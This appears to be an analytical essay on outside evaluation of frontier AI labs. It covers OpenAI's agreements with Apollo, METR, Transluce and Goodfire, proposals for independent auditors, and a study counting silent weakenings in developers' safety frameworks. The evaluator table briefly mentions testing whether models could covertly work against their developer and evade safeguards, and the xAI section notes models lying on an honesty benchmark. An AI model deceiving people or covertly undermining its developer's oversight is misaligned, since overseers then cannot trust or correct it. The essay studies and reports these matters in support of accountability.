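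OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than METR had proposed |
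| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish findings |

Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are weakest for what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can still say so.

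Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but did not think they fulfilled Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging, can speak only to certain staff, and leave after a few weeks or months. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, until recently a safety researcher at OpenAI, recalled asking colleagues why outsiders were still bargaining over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised much more. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two others, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. The three may have a grievance, but they had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report.

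As of late November, both companies have gone further than any developer had a year earlier. Anthropic has offered deeper access, while OpenAI has agreed to more assessments. OpenAI's assessments look more like a set of short projects than the standing arrangement its chief executive described.

### What developers fear

An evaluator who sits near a research team may overhear how the team trains its models and later join a rival. Attackers could also steal a developer's secrets through the evaluator. METR acknowledged in August 2026 that someone had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

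Embedding can reduce this second danger. The METR and Redwood researchers at OpenAI used company devices that never left the building, and staff accompanied them on site. This is safer than giving outsiders access to a secret model over the internet. But a constant escort may make employees less willing to speak freely.

Charnock and colleagues also worry that courts can order companies to hand over an auditor's findings, as one did with a report on a data breach at the bank Capital One. While embedded assessments are voluntary, careful companies take on a legal risk that secretive ones avoid. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will largely have to accept this risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone would be worth little.

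One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. It would protect secrets, but it would make comparisons like METR's report on four developers much harder. It would also reduce testers' bargaining power, because a tester with only one client has more to lose by offending it.

### Proposals for more independent testers

Most proposals try to set in advance the terms that testers now have to negotiate. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer could refuse a request only if it gave the evaluator a specific reason. Assessments would run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

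*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on conflicts of interest. It proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditing and industry, in either direction, would also have to observe a cooling-off period. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. But few people can do this work, and some of them may refuse it if a cooling-off period closes off their next job.

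Changing who pays for evaluations is harder. Kalkar and colleagues propose putting a common fund between those who pay for an evaluation and those who carry it out. They also want evaluators to be licensed as "independent verification organizations", with a public or standalone body overseeing them. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate such organizations but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028.

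Kalkar and colleagues are wary of embedding evaluators because it could make evaluation on the company's terms seem normal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, offers some support for this concern. Teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing, data, money or access to models never had more than partial independence. The same is true of an embedded evaluator that chooses its own questions but works on a company laptop, under a contract the company can decline to renew.

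### Influence over a revision

Even complete access would not give a tester a say in rule changes. An embedded evaluator could watch executives raise a threshold but have no right to object before the change took effect.

METR wrote in its review of gpt-oss that, ideally, a developer would publish its thresholds and not update them for each new model. As a compromise, METR suggested, the developer could give outside reviewers the exact thresholds before any evaluation that used them. In the invented trial with 120 novices, a tester who had the 95% rule in writing could have reported that the company switched to 90% after seeing the results. With Claude Mythos 5, a tester could have applied both the old and the new wording of the weapons threshold and published both answers, so that readers would know whether Anthropic's May revision had changed the result.

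Developers could also be required to respond to testers. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for the response, and a public plan listing which recommendations the company will adopt. Serious disagreements would go to the board or, at Anthropic, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Written answers are useful because they let readers challenge a developer's reasons. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI published three of its reasons and left out eight, so readers can dispute only those three.

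Neither remedy would stop a company that was willing to look bad. To do that, a tester would need the right to delay a board vote on a threshold until the directors had heard its findings. A short delay would do less damage than a veto if the tester was wrong. But the more a tester can delay, the more a developer gains by choosing an agreeable one, so this right makes sense only if somebody else appoints the tester and the developer can't dismiss it for an unwelcome report.

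None of OpenAI's four agreements, as Mowshowitz describes them, includes such a right. The closest is Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, for which OpenAI intends to share information on how evaluation results inform its model release decisions.

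## What a count of published revisions shows

Publicly disputed revisions may not be typical. Loosening a commitment makes news more easily than a minor tightening does, so a history built from disputes could make developers look worse than they are. It could also miss changes that nobody noticed. Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford tried to avoid both problems in *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 preprint, by comparing old and new frameworks one commitment at a time.

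### How the count works

Zhu collected 43 framework texts from the twelve developers that had published one. Developers had replaced nine of these texts with changed ones without assigning a new version number. Seven developers had issued more than one version. Zhu traced twelve of their revisions, first looking for each old commitment's counterpart in the new text, then for new commitments with no counterpart in the old one. This produced 710 commitments.

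A commitment here is any statement that the company will, aims to or may do something. Zhu coded each one as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted only material changes, such as replacing "will" with "may", and ignored changes such as moving a paragraph. If a commitment became stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu coded it as weakened. Zhu found 480 material changes, of which 174 were additions.

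The next step was to read the developer's revision account and ask whether someone who saw nothing else would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change counted as announced. If the account didn't mention it at all, the change counted as silent. Zhu calls changes in between partially announced. Microsoft, for example, had promised to hold an "explicit discussion" every six months about how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which its changelog described as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader of the changelog learns that the schedule changed, but not that Microsoft had halved the minimum frequency.

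The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the revision account does not identify. Of the 392 material changes that came with an account, developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 unmentioned. The strict rate counts partial announcements as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

strict: (134 + 118) / 392 = 252 / 392 ≈ 64%

lenient: 118 / 392 ≈ 30%

The strict rate is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a developer has lowered a standard, because the word "adjusting" doesn't indicate the direction of a change. Someone who only wants to know which parts of the document to reread is better served, because when Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the account identified any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

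Neither rate includes xAI, which revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes. Zhu left out its 88 material changes because there was no account to compare them with. This exclusion makes the industry look better, since counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% (340 of 480) and the lenient rate to 43% (206 of 480).

### Three-quarters of changes to existing promises weaken them

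Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, and the rest strengthened it. Zhu's rule for mixed changes raises this figure only slightly, since excluding those changes gives 70%. The results differ a good deal between developers.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weaken them |
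|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, beta to second version (April 2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
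| Microsoft, first to second version (February 2026) | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, first version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions (2025–2026) | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

Fewer than half of the changes were weakenings in three of the twelve revisions: DeepMind's latest, Meta's, and one of xAI's that changed only four existing commitments. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also judged that DeepMind's latest revision improved the framework overall, though it called the new governance section thin.

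The 75% figure covers only promises that a company had already made, so it does not show that frameworks as a whole have become weaker. It leaves out 174 additions, 57 of them from Meta's revision. If every addition counted as a strengthening, strengthenings would slightly outnumber weakenings, by 250 to 230. The result therefore depends heavily on how additions are counted, though counting them all as strengthenings is too generous, because some give a company more freedom.

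The count also gives every commitment the same weight, so Anthropic's promise to pause counts no more than Microsoft's meeting schedule. A document can become longer and more detailed while its most demanding commitments become vaguer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

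### What the changed clauses said

In version 2.0, for example, DeepMind's threshold for AI research covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 covers a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and no longer gives the 2x figure or a fixed period of comparison.

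The new threshold also drops the word "can", which may matter more. Read literally, the old threshold covered a model that could speed up research even if nobody had yet used it that way, while the new one applies only after the acceleration has happened. Google's alert thresholds should still flag a model before that point. The old text gave "2x" only as an example, marked with "e.g.", but without it, readers who agree that progress has sped up by 50% have nothing in the text to help them decide whether that is "substantial".

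In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the most critical threats. Zhu coded the change as partially announced because the post mentions the definitions but does not indicate that one of them no longer includes a number.

Stelling and colleagues were scoring frameworks when DeepMind and xAI revised theirs, so they could compare versions. They found that DeepMind had replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It had also changed its commitment on updating safety cases through red-teaming and new threat models, from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both changes lowered its scores. DeepMind tightened other parts of its framework. For instance, it extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that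 reach its AI research thresholds, a change that Flynn and colleagues described clearly.

In its 2023 beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its model releases. The 2025 version leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this change or a new footnote under which smaller or modified versions of a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Stelling and colleagues noticed that the 2025 version also dropped the beta's workstream for finding new kinds of risk.

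OpenAI did list its competitor clause, the most criticized provision in the new framework. Meta was just as direct about its biggest concession. Its 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that reached "high" risk. The 2026 version allows release if strong evidence shows that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, and Meta's changelog lists the measure as "changed from 'Do not release' to 'Deploy with mitigations.'"

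In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework file with a revised text but kept the same version number, so anyone who had downloaded the original could not tell from the number that the text had changed. The revision narrowed the framework's coverage from models that matched or exceeded the abilities of existing frontier models to only those that exceeded them.

Zhu also found an unannounced change in Anthropic's October 2024 revision. In 2023, Anthropic had promised a pause or delay if it could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. In the revision, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". A narrower promise to pause training remained in the policy until February 2026, but Anthropic had begun to weaken the general promise well before the announcement that drew the criticism.

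### xAI's disappearing number

xAI's revisions are the hardest to follow. Its draft of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders attack its safeguards. Six months later, according to Stelling and colleagues, the text said only that xAI "may" give outside red teams or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately had become "we may notify".

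The August 2025 framework did contain an unusually clear threshold. xAI would deploy a system only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

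In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with general "risk acceptance criteria" that include a margin of security. It published no reason for the change, though there are respectable ones. A single honesty score is a poor measure of whether a company could lose control of a model, and one lie in two is a strange limit. But the change came after a model had exceeded the limit and xAI had read the rule in a way that excused it. Outsiders can't tell whether those events led xAI to drop the limit.

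### Which changes developers mention

Developers are less forthcoming about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings went unidentified (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) and 62% of additions. The differences were largest in DeepMind's two revisions. Its accounts fully identified none of the 23 weakenings but identified 11 of the 17 strengthenings.

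The same pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions that had an account, all except Anthropic's October 2024 revision. If direction made no difference and each revision was equally likely to go either way, at least seven of the eight would show this pattern about 3.5% of the time (9 ÷ 256). This result is weaker than it sounds because some of the comparisons are very small. OpenAI's revision contained two strengthenings, and Anthropic's February 2026 revision contained four.

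On the lenient measure, the difference almost disappears. Developers failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a gap that chance could easily produce. When they do mention a change, they tend to make it clear if the commitment got stronger but name only the subject if it got weaker.

Longer accounts don't seem to be more complete. Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and left 67% of the changes unidentified or only partly identified. For DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1, the figure was 48%. Accounts with more separate items tended to leave out less, though eight revisions are too few to establish this. Zhu also compared changelogs with narrative announcements, but the difference (61% against 70%) could be due to chance.

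Stelling and colleagues, who favour change logs that give reasons, cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as proof that a company can explain its changes. But explaining the main change is not enough, because readers also need a list of the others. Anthropic's explanation did not mention, for example, that the company had also dropped its rule of testing a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

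### How far to trust the figures

The study has a single author, Zhu, and is still under review. An Anthropic Claude model did the first round of coding using a fixed set of rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them and changing one. After three new runs of the first round gave different results for some rows, Zhu re-examined 249 rows. The two second coders, who worked on a sample of fifty, were also Claude models.

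Anthropic wrote some of the documents, and Claude might favour its maker. The results don't suggest that it did so in judging the direction of changes, since Anthropic's 2026 revision has nearly the highest share of weakenings in the study. The overall result also doesn't depend on Anthropic's two revisions. Without them, the strict rate would be 66% (150 of 227), and 67% of the changes to existing commitments would still be weakenings. But models from the same family could share a blind spot that agreement among them would not reveal, so a human second coder would be a better check.

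The coders had the most trouble judging whether an account had announced a change. Agreement between the second coders and Zhu's final codes, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.94 or higher on whether a change was material, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it, partially announced it or left it out. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Researchers commonly look for 0.8 and treat anything below about 0.67 with suspicion.

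One case shows how a coder can change their mind about a revision. Anthropic once promised to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them adequately, and dropped that promise in version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic said it was giving up hard unilateral commitments in general but did not mention this one. Zhu first coded the change as partially announced and later as announced, and either coding is defensible.

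Decisions like this barely affect the strict rate, which fell from 67% to 64% after the re-examination. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu moved 80 changes from "silent" to "partially announced". It would be unwise to rely on the lenient figure, or on the finding that good and bad news go unmentioned equally often.

Even a perfect count of texts could miss what companies do. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer might tighten its internal process while simplifying its public document. The count also leaves out the monitoring rules that OpenAI adopted in 2026 outside its Preparedness Framework.

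The opposite also happens. Google promises a further risk assessment when a model gains "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, then said Google had run additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggests that the update had been running on a new model. Google did not revise its framework during this period, so a count of revisions does not include the episode.

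Zhu did not record whether a test result preceded each change, which is the most important gap for anyone asking whether developers learn from evaluations. The coding shows whether a commitment became stronger or weaker, but not whether the change was wise. Dropping a requirement counts as a weakening even if the requirement was impossible to meet, as Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer arguably was. The 230 weakenings must include some sensible corrections and some changes made for convenience, and the data don't distinguish them.

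### Four explanations compared

Weakenings may dominate because the first promises were too broad, but the evidence for this is limited. Companies wrote those promises before they had applied any framework, and may have learned only later which ones they could not keep. Such ambitious first drafts would leave more to weaken than to strengthen. If this explanation is right, weakening should become less common as the texts mature. Its share of the changes to existing commitments fell only slightly, from 78% in revisions completed before 2026 to 72% in later ones. DeepMind's share fell from 74% to 38%, but Anthropic's rose from 82% in its first revision to 93% in 2026. A company that had honestly learned that a promise was too broad would also have little reason to be vague about narrowing it.

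The vagueness may have a more innocent explanation. In her study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described "structural secrecy", in which specialists each see their own part of an organization's work and nobody sees how the small departures add up. If the people who write a changelog know only about the changes they intended, they will leave out other changes, whether good or bad. That fits the lenient figures and the uneven coverage of subjects, since developers failed to identify 78% of changes to governance but only 46% of changes to the scope of their evaluations. It does not explain why they describe strengthenings more clearly.

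A third possibility is that organizations publicize their gains but not their losses. Sociologists have long described organizations that maintain an impressive formal structure for outsiders while arranging their actual work around other needs. Zhu thinks this explanation best fits the difference between weakenings and strengthenings, but does not infer that anyone meant to mislead, because the staff who write the accounts may just be proud of what they added.

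Changes to thresholds support this reading. Developers' accounts omit only 18% of these changes but fail to identify 60% on the strict measure, so developers usually tell readers that a threshold has changed but often not in which direction. Other evidence counts against this reading. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all openly announced their most embarrassing concessions, though a company may calculate that journalists will find a change that large anyway. DeepMind also gave its most favourable revision, version 3.1, the least publicity, announcing it in a short note added to a seven-month-old post.

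The last explanation is bargaining power. On this view, a company keeps a promise if someone with influence over it wants the promise kept, and otherwise drops it when it becomes expensive. Gallagher argues that competition makes this nearly inevitable, and cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient" because their investors and computing suppliers would not tolerate the cost.

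If this explanation is right, companies should first drop the promises whose beneficiaries cannot enforce them. The promises of outside access at OpenAI and xAI fit this pattern, since testers could not enforce them. Microsoft's review schedule fits too. The company moved from two reviews a year to the one that regulators require, which suggests that it felt bound only by the legal minimum.

But a few good examples are weak evidence, because bargaining power can explain almost any outcome after the fact. One can attribute a tightened rule to strong legal pressure and a loosened one to strong market pressure. Only 20 of the 480 material changes concern outside parties, and published texts don't show who objected to a draft. A fairer test would compare the date of each change with the dates of nearby test results, releases and legal deadlines, and check whether companies tend to weaken rules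 shortly before releases. Nobody appears to have done this across companies.

These explanations can all be partly true. The first plausibly explains much of the early weakening, but it is a poor explanation for the 2026 changes at Anthropic. The second and third are good explanations for what developers forget to mention and how they word what they do mention, respectively. The fourth may matter most for the promises outsiders care about, but the count is of little use for testing it.

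### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that developers should have to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Neither California's law nor the European code requires such a list. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before California's law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. These figures give no sign that the law helped, but eight revisions are too few to show that it made matters worse.

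Zhu suggests that a marked-up comparison of the two texts, known as a redline, would satisfy the duty. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu checked the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that its redline marked all five material changes. However, Anthropic's written accounts did not fully identify two of these changes, and the redline shows only that their wording changed, not in which direction. Redlines also work best for small edits. When a company rewrites a whole document, nearly everything is marked, and a reader has to repeat most of Zhu's work.

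A list that had to state the direction of each revision would be harder to write but more useful. Companies would dispute some of the labels, often with reason. For example, Anthropic's weapons threshold of May 2026 became broader in one respect and narrower in another, so an accurate entry would have to include both changes.

The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the company's document for California's law, lists a revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons without stating whether it became easier or harder to cross. The entry is dated 8 June 2026, the day before the company released Mythos 5, and gives the same general reason as the voluntary policy. Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier text, so readers cannot determine the direction of the change from the company's own record.
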